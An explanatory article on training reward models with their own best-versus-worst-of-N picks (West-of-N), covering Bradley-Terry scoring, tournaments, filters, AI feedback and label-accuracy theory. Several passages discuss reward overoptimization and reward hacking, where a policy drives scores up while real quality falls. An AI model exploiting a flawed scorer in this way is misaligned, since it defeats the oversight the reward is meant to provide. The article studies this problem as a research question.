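# Training reward models on their own best-versus-worst-of-N picks

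## What is a reward model, and why train one on its own labels?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers fit it to human judgements and then use its scores to train a language model, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the success of ChatGPT and Claude to RLHF. The human judgements are the expensive part, and they become less useful as the language model changes. One way to get more labels cheaply is to have the reward model supply them. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) does this by sampling many responses to a prompt and keeping the highest-scored and lowest-scored as a new training example.

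### From comparisons to a score

Developers train a reward model on comparisons between responses. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The prompt and the marked responses together are called a preference pair. Developers usually copy an existing language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the copy to give the higher number to the response the annotator chose.

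This requires a formula that links two scores to one choice. RLHF borrows one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of responses A and B. The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

and the training loss on a pair where the annotator chose A is the negative logarithm of that probability, which simplifies to

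loss = log(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores more strongly in the opposite direction. Once a correctly ordered pair has a gap of 3, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is only 0.05, so further training on that pair changes the scores very little. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing because the formula uses only their difference, so a reward of 1.5 can only be interpreted relative to other scores.

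The next step is to train the language model against these scores. The language model in this role is the policy. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), has the policy write responses to many prompts, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the initial model's, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

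Best-of-N sampling uses the same scores without training the policy. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest score is the answer. This also shifts the distribution of answers, by exactly log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.2 for N = 64 and about 6 for N = 1,000. Researchers often use best-of-N as a quick indication of what a reward model would do to a policy, because it is much simpler than reinforcement learning.

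A Bradley-Terry reward model is pointwise, meaning it scores one response at a time. A pairwise model takes two responses together and returns the probability that the first is better. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) build a pairwise model by giving a language model the prompt and two responses labelled A and B, then reading off the probability it assigns to each letter as the next word. They shuffle the order of the responses in the training data because such models can favour whichever response comes first.

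Each design has drawbacks. Pointwise scores force preferences into a single ranking, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. Pairwise models don't have this constraint, and Pace and colleagues report, following earlier work, that they can be more accurate on the same data. But ranking 64 responses by comparing every pair takes 2,016 comparisons, so Pace and colleagues run a tournament instead. Their reinforcement learning also requires one number per response, which a pairwise model doesn't directly provide. A judge is similar to a pairwise model. It is a language model prompted or trained to pick the better of two responses, usually after writing out some reasoning.

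### Why a reward model loses accuracy

A response is on-policy if it was sampled from the policy that the reward model will be used on, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as another company's model or an earlier version of the same policy. Human comparison data is often off-policy from the start, and it becomes more so with every training step, because training changes what the policy writes.

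Suppose a reward model is fitted to comparisons in which nearly all responses are short and the longer one usually contains more useful detail. The model could do well by scoring longer responses higher. If the policy then starts to produce two-thousand-word answers that are mostly padding, the same rule gives high scores to bad answers. This example is invented, but Lambert and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found a strong correlation between output length and reward.

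More labels on the first policy's responses would not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even with unlimited labels of this kind, the procedure can fall short of the best policy. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly has to compromise, and the best compromise for the first policy's responses is in general not the best one for a later policy's. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that pairwise models suffer less from this problem, since an ideal one would give the same answer whatever distribution the two responses came from. With finite data the advantage is only partial, because pairwise models are also more accurate where they have had more examples.

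Training against a reward model risks overoptimization, which means optimizing so hard against the model that its score keeps rising while the quality people care about levels off or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Asking people to rate every policy along the way would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models. As optimization went on, the stand-in's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, they fitted its rise and fall with the curve

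true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β (no relation to the penalty above) depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α / 2β and declines from there. Reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher true scores and less decline, whereas those with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The stand-in always gave the same verdict on the same pair, which human annotators do not, so the shape of the curve carries over to real RLHF better than its numbers do.

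Until recently, it was unclear how much more data helps. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. The law fits their measurements closely. Taken at face value, it implies that going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 11%. However, all the labels behind this law came from the true judge of quality, so the law can't be used to estimate how much labels made by the reward model itself would help.

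The usual remedy for an outdated reward model is to collect new human comparisons on the current policy's responses. Pace and colleagues report that Meta did this repeatedly while developing Llama 2. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a trade-off in which collecting new labels too often wastes some of the information in the existing ones, while collecting them too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

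Each round also needs people to read and compare thousands of pairs, and *MetaRM* (2024) calls this continual collection "resource and time-intensive". The labels are noisy too. Annotators disagree often enough that, according to Lambert and colleagues, accuracy on some widely used sets of human comparisons is at most 60% to 70%. In OpenAI's early work on summarization, doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, and Pace and colleagues use that figure as their benchmark for the gain from extra human data.

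### Self-training

Self-training is an old way to deal with a shortage of labels in machine learning. A teacher model is trained on a small labelled set and then labels a larger unlabelled set, and a student model trains on both. The teacher's labels are called pseudo-labels. The student trains on them as if they were correct, though no person has checked them.

Pace and colleagues credit the idea to Scudder's *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (1965), which analysed a machine for detecting a fixed but unknown pattern. Given correct labels, the machine converges to the best possible detector. If it is trained on its own output instead of correct labels, it does not converge to that detector, but it performs almost as well "in any practical case".

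Half a century later, the method produced a strong result in image recognition. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues at Google (2019) trained a teacher model on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and had it label 300 million other images. They discarded images on which the teacher had low confidence and balanced the number per category. The student model was at least as large as the teacher and had a harder task, because it had to reproduce the teacher's labels for clean images from distorted versions, with parts of its own network randomly switched off. The student then became the next teacher, for three rounds in all.

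Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 85.0% to 88.4%. Xie and colleagues attribute 0.5 points of the gain to the larger network and 2.9 to self-training. When teacher and student were the same size and the process ran only once, the gain was about 0.8 points. This is the more relevant, though less encouraging, comparison for a reward model of fixed size.

Reward models look well suited to self-training because their unlabelled data takes almost no effort to produce. Anyone with a list of prompts can have the policy write as many responses as needed, and those responses are on-policy by construction. He et al. and Pace et al. both applied self-training to reward models in 2024. The obvious risk is that training gives a wrong pseudo-label the same weight as a right one, so a teacher model that overrates long answers will produce labels that overrate them too. Comparisons between two essays also often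 have no settled correct label, whereas a photograph of a dog does.

### How researchers test a reward model

The most direct test of a reward model is its accuracy on human comparisons held out of training, which is the share of pairs where it gives the annotator's choice the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. Because annotators disagree, a perfect score is out of reach on most such sets, and a gain of two percentage points can matter more than it sounds.

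RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, tries to get around the disagreement by using pairs where one response is better for a reason that someone has checked. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four sections:

| Section | Prompts | What the pairs contain |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Stronger and weaker answers to open-ended requests |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Trick questions, and polished answers to a slightly different request |
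| Safety | 740 | Requests a model should refuse, and harmless ones that only look dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct and faulty mathematics and computer code |

The overall score also includes a fifth section, made of older human-preference test sets, at half weight, though some later work reports only the main four. He and colleagues point out, citing earlier work, that the Chat section tends to favour longer answers and Chat Hard simpler ones. A small model can therefore improve on one by getting worse on the other, and the average can hide this trade-off.

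A reward model with a high benchmark score also doesn't always produce a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of the time, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

Several of the same researchers followed it with a harder version, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that no earlier test had used. The prompts cover factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In all but the last group, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Researchers were still using the benchmark in mid-2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested judges on every part except the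 questions with several right answers.

Malik and colleagues also found that, across 113 reward models, the new score correlated strongly (0.87) with how well each model picked the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The score predicted the results of PPO much less well. Reward models built from a different starting model than the policy often failed to improve the policy, even when they ranked near the top of the benchmark.

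That is a reason to test reward models on the policy's own responses, as the best-of-N win rate does. Pace and colleagues sample 64 responses to each prompt from the policy as it is before reinforcement learning. A separate rater then compares the response that the reward model ranks first with a single ordinary response from the same policy. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the top-ranked response wins, so a reward model that ranked at random would score about 50%.

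The rater has to be separate because a reward model grading its own top picks would repeat its own scoring mistakes. Pace and colleagues use two raters, GPT-4 and a small pairwise model trained on held-out human comparisons. Neither rater is human, and if a rater shared the reward model's bias toward long answers, that bias would raise the win rate.

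## How are best-versus-worst pairs made and used?

West-of-N starts from a policy, a set of labelled comparisons and a list of prompts without labels, and it ends with a new reward model. The name is short for best-of-N plus worst-of-N. The procedure of Pace and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Train a teacher on the labelled comparisons.
2. Have the policy write N responses to each unlabelled prompt.
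3. Use the teacher to find the best and the worst of the N, and store those two as a preference pair with the best marked as preferred.
4. Optionally, filter out some of the pairs.
5. Train a new reward model, the student, on the labelled comparisons and the new pairs together.

Pace and colleagues set N to 64 and sampled at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 1, the policy draws each word with the probability it assigns to that word. Lower temperatures favour the likelier words, so the 64 responses differ less from one another. The researchers trained the student on equal numbers of labelled comparisons and best-versus-worst pairs. They took the labelled comparisons from half of an existing data set and the unlabelled prompts from the other half, ignoring its labels. This let them train another reward model on the full set as a benchmark.

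One data set contains about 64,000 comparisons, each between two summaries of a Reddit post. Half of these comparisons cover at most 32,000 prompts, so the method needs up to two million sampled summaries to produce 32,000 pairs. The summaries are limited to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they take much less computation to generate than long answers would.

Ordinary self-training would sample two responses to each prompt and mark whichever one the teacher prefers. The teacher then has to label every pair, including near-ties that it can barely tell apart. West-of-N looks for the pair on which the teacher is most confident:

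(best, worst) = the pair (A, B) among the N responses with the highest P(A over B) according to the teacher

If the teacher is a Bradley-Terry model, this probability depends only on r(A) − r(B), so its most confident prediction is always for the pair made of the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses. With N = 2 there is only one pair, and the method reduces to ordinary self-training.

### A worked example

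Suppose the prompt is "How do I get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt?" and N is 8. The policy generates eight responses, and a Bradley-Terry teacher scores them. The responses and scores here are invented.

| Response | Score | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| A. Blot, rinse in cold water, soak in detergent, check before tumble-drying | 2.1 | Preferred |
| B. The same steps without the advice about drying | 1.7 | None |
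| C. Blot, then apply salt and cold water | 1.2 | None |
| D. Soak overnight in detergent | 0.9 | None |
| E. Take the shirt to a dry cleaner | 0.6 | None |
| F. Wash it as usual | 0.1 | None |
| G. Four paragraphs about wine, with one tip at the end | −0.4 | None |
| H. Iron the stain until it is dry, then wash | −1.3 | Rejected |

The gap between A and H is 3.4, so the teacher's estimated probability that a person would prefer A is 0.97. The eight responses can form 28 pairs, and 11 of these have a gap below 1, which puts the teacher's estimated probability that its label is correct below 0.73. A pair drawn at random would have about a 40% chance of being one of these 11.

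The pair leaves out responses B to G, even though the policy generated them and the teacher scored them. The student's training data therefore omits the fact that B scored close to A and G scored well above H.

The stored pair also omits the size of the score gap. Suppose another prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and all eight responses correctly name Canberra, with scores from 1.6 to 1.9. The teacher's confidence that the highest-scoring response is better than the lowest-scoring one is only 0.57, but the pair is stored in the same form as the one about the wine stain. In Pace and colleagues' version, the student is a language model that learns to output "good" for a preferred response and "bad" for a rejected one, a format they took from *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). It would learn to rate one correct answer as good and an almost identical one as bad.

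### The tournament

Pace and colleagues chose a pairwise teacher for its accuracy, although a pointwise teacher needs only 64 scores to rank 64 responses. Zhao and colleagues had trained both kinds from the same 11-billion-parameter network on human comparisons of summaries. Their pairwise model agreed with the human raters on 73.2% of held-out comparisons and their pointwise model on 71.3%. Pace and colleagues' student is pointwise, because reinforcement learning requires it.

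Pace and colleagues adapted their tournament from one by Zhao and colleagues. With four candidates, Zhao and colleagues compare the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then compare the two winners. Each comparison eliminates one candidate, so finding the best of 64 takes 63 comparisons.

West-of-N also needs the worst response, so the losers keep playing too. For N = 64, the count is:

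- 32 comparisons in the first round, between randomly paired responses
- 31 among the 32 winners, to find the best
- 31 among the 32 losers, to find the worst

This takes 94 comparisons when N is 64, and 3N/2 − 2 for any N that is a power of two. Comparing every possible pair would take 2,016. Over 32,000 prompts, the totals are about 3 million and 65 million.

This saving makes the picks somewhat less reliable. The best response has to win six comparisons in a row, and a single wrong verdict eliminates it. A pairwise teacher's preferences can also be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), in which case the winner may depend on the random draw. The pair can still be useful despite these problems, because the response that knocks out the best one is often good itself, and the method only requires that the final winner be better than the final loser.

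*GRAM-R²* (2025), which trains reward models that write out their reasoning, finds the best of n responses by going through them in order and comparing each with the best so far. This takes 63 comparisons for 64 responses, and finding the worst the same way would take nearly as many more.

The order of two responses can affect which one a labeller prefers, so Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, query their labeller twice for each pair, reversing the order the second time, and average the results. Doing this in a West-of-N tournament would double the number of comparisons from 94 to 188.

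### The optional filters

Pace and colleagues describe two filters that they apply once they have a best-versus-worst pair for every prompt. The confidence filter computes the teacher's probability that the best response beats the worst, ranks the pairs by this probability, and drops those below a chosen quantile. It would remove the pair about Canberra before the one about the wine stain.

The likelihood filter works the same way with a different number, the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy assigns to the two responses:

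log π(best | prompt) + log π(worst | prompt)

A low value means the policy would seldom write these responses, so dropping those with low values keeps the training data close to what the policy usually produces. In both cases, the researchers chose the cutoff that gave the best reward model on validation data.

The likelihood filter may tend to remove pairs with long responses, because it uses total log-probability. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) note in *SimPO* that longer texts tend to have lower totals, since every additional word multiplies in another probability below 1. Dividing by length would avoid this, but the formula that Pace and colleagues give doesn't include that step.

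Later self-training methods check quality in different ways. Each round of GRAM-R² starts with 750,000 unlabelled examples and keeps 500,000 after checks on format and confidence. *ConsistRM* (2026) stores each input's pseudo-labels from previous iterations, averages them, and combines the average with the current preference to get a new label. This could smooth out labels that flip between iterations, but it would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

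### Training the policy on the same pairs

More often, researchers use best-versus-worst pairs to train the policy and leave the reward model as it was. They can do this without reinforcement learning by using preference optimization, which adjusts the policy directly on preference pairs. The best-known version is direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss has the same form as the loss for a Bradley-Terry reward model, except that the score r(A) becomes

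β × log(π(A) / π₀(A))

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy in training assigns to response A, π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model assigns to it, and β is a constant. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The same pair about the wine stain could be used to train a reward model, changing how it scores answers about laundry, or to train the policy, changing how it answers.

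Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, trained a policy on 10,000 human comparisons and then had it write four responses to each of 20,000 new instructions. An existing reward model scored the responses. For each instruction, the researchers kept only the best and worst responses as a pair. They then trained the policy again on the human comparisons and the new pairs together. With DPO, this second round raised the policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 50.2% to 53.6%, according to a language-model rater.

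Meng and colleagues did much the same, sampling five responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8 and scoring them with a small pairwise ranker. When they replaced the ranker with a stronger reward model, the resulting policies improved significantly. This is a good reason to want a better scorer, but neither experiment tests whether a scorer can improve by training on its own picks.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a larger example. The company trained a reward model on 10,000 human-annotated examples and used it to rank responses from several intermediate versions of its language model. Over 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training was synthetic. NVIDIA had used a prompted judge in earlier rounds, but switched to the reward model after it scored 0.87 on RewardBench's Chat Hard section, compared with 0.54 for the judge.

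NVIDIA also ran into the problem of the missing gap. Some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, and DPO still pushed the two apart, so the policy "unlearned" good responses. The company's remedy, reward-aware preference optimization, keeps both scores and trains the policy so that

β × log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β × log(π(B) / π₀(B)) ≈ η × (r(A) − r(B))

where η is a scaling constant. A pair with nearly equal scores then calls for only a small difference in the policy's probabilities. West-of-N has no such term, and the optional confidence filter is its only protection against close pairs.

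Labelled pairs can train either the policy or the reward model. When a fixed scorer labels pairs for the policy, its mistakes affect the policy's behaviour but leave the scorer unchanged. In West-of-N, the labels train the next scorer, which then supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning and can label further pairs. Self-rewarding language models use a single network to write the responses and judge them, so training the policy also trains the judge.

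### AI feedback and contrasting prompts

The best-known way to produce synthetic comparisons for a reward model is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A language model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and its choices replace some or all of the human labels. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced the method for harmlessness. The policy generates two responses, and another language model chooses between them in a multiple-choice question that includes a written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful response. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which they combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

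RLAIF usually stores a probability with each pair. If the labelling model assigns 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, the reward model trains toward those numbers. In *Constitutional AI*, these soft labels worked much better than plain winners and losers. A label close to 0.5 trains the reward model to score the two responses about equally, so soft labels also handle near-ties differently from West-of-N. This works only if the probabilities are realistic. When the labelling model wrote out its reasoning first, it tended to give probabilities near 0 or 1, and the researchers got their best results by limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

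Lee and colleagues replaced all human labels with AI labels (RLAIF) and compared the result with ordinary RLHF. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, against 73% for the RLHF policy, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, but combining the two gave no improvement over human labels alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the AI labeller as a stand-in for the human comparison probability. It identifies the key open questions as how closely the labeller agrees with human judgement and what effect its bias has.

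Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (*RLCD*; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) makes preference pairs without a labeller. It uses two versions of each prompt, for instance one that asks for a harmless response and one that asks for a harmful response. The language model answers both, and the answer to the harmless version is automatically treated as preferred. The two prompts should otherwise be as similar as possible, so that the responses differ mainly in harmlessness.

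Yang and colleagues used contrasting prompts to avoid the near-ties that arise when both responses come from the same prompt, as in RLAIF. In one of their examples, a user wants to spread a damaging claim about someone. Both RLAIF responses went along with the request, and the labeller, a 7-billion-parameter model, preferred one with a probability of 0.58. This was a wider margin than in about 60% of its other comparisons, so most of its preferences were close to 50-50. With contrasting prompts, one response called the plan a bad idea and the other encouraged it.

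RLCD's labels can still be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the response to the positive prompt may not be the better one, because a language model may misunderstand an instruction and sampling is random. Its method therefore adds a scoring step. Pace and colleagues object instead that the responses are off-policy. Users don't ask for harmful or incoherent answers, so a reward model trained on such answers learns about text that the policy may rarely write.

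Like RLAIF, West-of-N uses the same prompt for every response, but it gets its contrast by sampling 64 responses to find a good one and a bad one. The responses stay on-policy, but each pair takes 64 samples, whereas RLAIF and RLCD need two. West-of-N also needs labelled comparisons to train its teacher, while RLAIF can start from a general-purpose language model and a written instruction.

Pace and colleagues class RLAIF as on-policy but noisy and RLCD as off-policy and noisy. Their experiments did not test those differences cleanly. For RLAIF, a language model relabeled response pairs from the existing human data sets, which were already off-policy. For RLCD, they used summaries from a larger model in one case and Yang and colleagues' published data in the other, so the responses did not come from the policy. Both methods could use the policy's own responses if the policy can follow the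 contrasting instructions. Their policy could not, because it had been trained only to summarize.

West-of-N can be combined with RLAIF or RLCD, because the labelled comparisons that train its teacher need not come from people. Pace and colleagues also trained teachers on both kinds of data. With RLAIF data, the whole pipeline runs without human comparisons, but the student inherits the AI labeller's errors as well as the teacher's own.

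## How often is the best-scored response really better than the worst?

The student trains on every best-versus-worst pair as if its label were correct, so label accuracy matters. Pace and colleagues prove that this accuracy is high when N is large and the teacher is good, and they also checked it by having GPT-4 rate the pairs. But the proof relies on assumptions that real reward models are unlikely to meet. A simple model of noisy scores gives a better idea of what to expect at N = 64 and shows what could go wrong.

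### The theorem and its proof

Write P*(A over B) for the true probability that a person prefers A, as opposed to the teacher's estimate, P(A over B). The theorem assumes that the two never differ by more than some number ε, for any prompt and any pair of responses. It concludes that, as N grows without limit,

P*(best over worst) ≥ 1 − 2ε

If the teacher's estimates are never off by more than 0.05, for example, a person would agree with the label at least 90% of the time. The proof takes five steps:

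1. P(best over worst) ≥ P(A over B) for all responses A and B. The method picks the pair on which the teacher is most confident, and with unlimited samples every possible response is eventually among the candidates.
2. P*(best over worst) ≥ P(best over worst) − ε, because the teacher's estimate for the chosen pair is at most ε too high.
3. P(A over B) ≥ P*(A over B) − ε, because its estimate for any other pair is at most ε too low.
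4. Putting these together, P*(best over worst) ≥ P*(A over B) − 2ε for all A and B.
5. Now let A and B be a pair on which people's preference is certain, so that P*(A over B) = 1. This gives 1 − 2ε.

The error counts twice because the teacher can overrate the pair it picks and underrate the pair it should have picked. Suppose ε is 0.1. People always prefer A to B and prefer C to D 80% of the time, but the teacher assigns both preferences a probability of 0.9. It could therefore pick C and D, and a person would then agree with the label 80% of the time, the lowest rate the bound allows.

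At ε = 0.25 the guarantee is 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The teacher could then give 0.75 both to a pair on which everyone agrees and to a pair on which people are evenly split. If "better" means preferred by most people, any ε below 0.25 guarantees a correct label in the limit, but there is no guarantee at 0.25 or above.

It is hard to say which side of this line a real teacher is on. Pace and colleagues' three pairwise teachers agreed with 72.5%, 66.9% and 71.4% of held-out human comparisons, but these figures don't determine ε. A teacher that predicted every true probability exactly would have an ε of zero and could still score 72.5%, because annotators disagree with one another. A teacher could also be right on nearly every test pair and have an ε close to 1 because it was badly wrong on a single pair.

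### What the proof assumes

The least realistic assumption is that one small ε covers every possible pair. Training makes a reward model's errors small on average, but its error on a rare response can still be large. Best-versus-worst selection picks the responses with the most extreme scores, and a score can be extreme because the teacher's error is large. Pace and colleagues found that the selected responses become less probable under the policy as N grows.

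Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what happens to best-of-N sampling when the error is small only on average. They compare the chosen response with what a good policy would have written, and show that the shortfall in quality is at most of the order of

C × log(1/ε) / N + ε × √N

Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the scores over the policy's responses, and C measures how rarely the policy produces the kind of response that the good policy would. The formula leaves out constants. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a response whose score is far too high.

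A small example shows where the √N comes from. Suppose a scorer works on a scale from 0 to 1 and is exactly right except on one kind of response, which it overrates by a full point. If 1 in 64 of the policy's responses are of this kind, the scorer's root-mean-square error is only 1/√64, or 0.125. A sample of 2 includes such a response 3% of the time, so the error does little harm on average. A sample of 64 includes one 63% of the time, and whenever it does, the scorer ranks an overrated response best.

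Huang and colleagues also proved that the shortfall does grow like this on some problems. They observed the same pattern in an experiment with grade-school math questions, where the accuracy of the chosen answers rose with N and then fell. Their analysis covers only the choice of the best response. West-of-N also chooses the worst, so errors can occur when the teacher scores a poor response too high or a good one too low.

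Step 5 assumes that the true preference is certain for at least one pair of responses, an assumption missing from the theorem's statement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no such pair exists, because no finite gap in reward gives a probability of 1. If the highest true preference probability for a prompt is s, the guarantee drops to s − 2ε. For a prompt like the one about the capital of Australia, where nearly every response is right, s might be 0.6. An ε of 0.05 would then reduce the guarantee to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

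Unlimited sampling is supposed to take care of this, because a policy that can write anything will eventually write something terrible. A language model does give nearly every string of words some probability, but a response with a probability of one in a million is unlikely to appear among 64 samples. For finite N, the same steps prove something weaker:

P*(best over worst) ≥ (the highest P* of any pair among the N) − 2ε

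This version doesn't require the policy to be able to produce every response, but the teacher must find its own most confident pair, which a knockout tournament does only approximately. It also doesn't show how quickly accuracy rises with N, or whether N = 64 is enough.

### A model with normal noise

The following model is an illustration and does not come from Pace and colleagues. Suppose that

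score = true quality + noise

where quality follows a normal distribution across the responses to a prompt. The noise is also normal, and it is independent of quality and of the noise on every other response. Let the standard deviation of the noise be four-thirds that of quality. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.6.

With N = 2, the label is correct when the difference in score and the difference in quality have the same sign. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the probability of this is

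1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

To see why, we can plot the two differences against each other and rescale the axes so that the cloud of points becomes circular. The points where the signs agree fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ), out of the circle's 2π. For ρ = 0.6, this gives 70%.

For larger N, the accuracy depends on the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If that gap is g standard deviations of the score, the true difference in quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0.6g and a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13, in units of the standard deviation of quality. The probability that the label is correct is therefore Φ(0.53g), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging this over the gaps that occur at each N gives the following:

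| N | Average gap between highest and lowest score | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 standard deviations | 70% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 92% |
| 64 | 4.7 | 99% |

A wide gap makes the label more reliable because the uncertainty about the true difference does not depend on the gap's size. If one response leads another by one standard deviation, noise could easily account for the whole lead. For a lead of 4.7 standard deviations to be misleading, noise would have to greatly raise one response's score and greatly lower the other's, by enough to outweigh any real difference between them.

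The labels can be accurate even when the scores are noisy. The top-scored response out of 64 scores 2.3 standard deviations above average, and in this model 64% of that lead is noise. The label is still right 99% of the time because the other 36% reflects real quality, and the same share of the bottom-scored response's deficit does too. On average, the top-scored response is 1.4 standard deviations of quality above the mean, and the bottom-scored response is 1.4 below it.

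*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a general limit on this overstatement. If the scorer's errors average zero for a prompt and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, then on average the selected response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v × log N). In the model above, with scores scaled to a variance of 1, the limit for N = 64 is 2.3 and the actual overstatement is 1.5.

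The gap between the best and worst scores widens slowly as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution is on average at most √(2 log N), and approaches that value as N grows. Squaring N, for example from 64 to 4,096, raises this bound by only 41%.

All these figures depend on the assumed correlation of 0.6. That value is plausible, because the test accuracies of Pace and colleagues' three teachers correspond to correlations of 0.65, 0.51 and 0.62 under the formula for N = 2. But that calculation treats the annotators' choices as correct, and it uses pairs from existing data sets, whose responses may differ from each other more than 64 samples from one policy do.

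A more recent measurement is less encouraging. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference labels. The correlation across all responses was 0.47, but much of this arose because some prompts got weaker responses than others, and both sets of scores reflected that. West-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, and among those the correlation was 0.27.

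With a correlation of 0.27, the model's label accuracy drops to 59% for N = 2, 71% for N = 8 and 82% for N = 64. These figures are probably too low for Pace and colleagues' teachers, which were trained on human comparisons for the same task and compared responses in pairs. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. It did much better when Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly.

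Its accuracy in those direct comparisons rose from 66.3% for pairs whose reference labels were close together to 94.1% for pairs whose labels were far apart. This supports the idea that pairs with a large difference in quality are easier to label. But West-of-N has to select pairs by the teacher's scores, and a large difference in score reliably indicates a large difference in quality only if the teacher's errors are rarely big enough to produce such a difference by themselves.

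### When the errors are not normal

The model's reassuring numbers depend on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential, the top score may be almost entirely error.

The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the difference. In a normal distribution, a value at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above it. Extreme values become rare so quickly that a very high score most likely comes from fairly high quality combined with fairly large noise. If the noise is heavy-tailed and quality is not, a very high score most likely comes from a single enormous error on an otherwise ordinary response. Selecting harder then improves expected quality at first, but eventually it falls back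 to the average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for scores whose errors are independent of quality. If the error has sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the expected quality of responses scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises, so a very high score is no evidence of high quality. If the error's tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold.

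Heavy-tailed scoring errors in both directions would eventually make best-versus-worst labels no more accurate than chance as N grows, since the best- and worst-scored responses would both be ordinary responses with enormous errors. For example, suppose the normal model has a correlation of 0.6, and 2% of responses get a huge extra error, equally likely to be upward or downward. These errors vary in size but always outweigh everything else. Label accuracy is then about 70% for N = 2, as before, 89% for N = 8, 81% for N = 64, and close to 50% for N = 512. Accuracy eventually falls because larger samples are more likely to include huge errors in both directions.

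Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores were approximately normal. An automated search for strings with extreme scores found only modest scores. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

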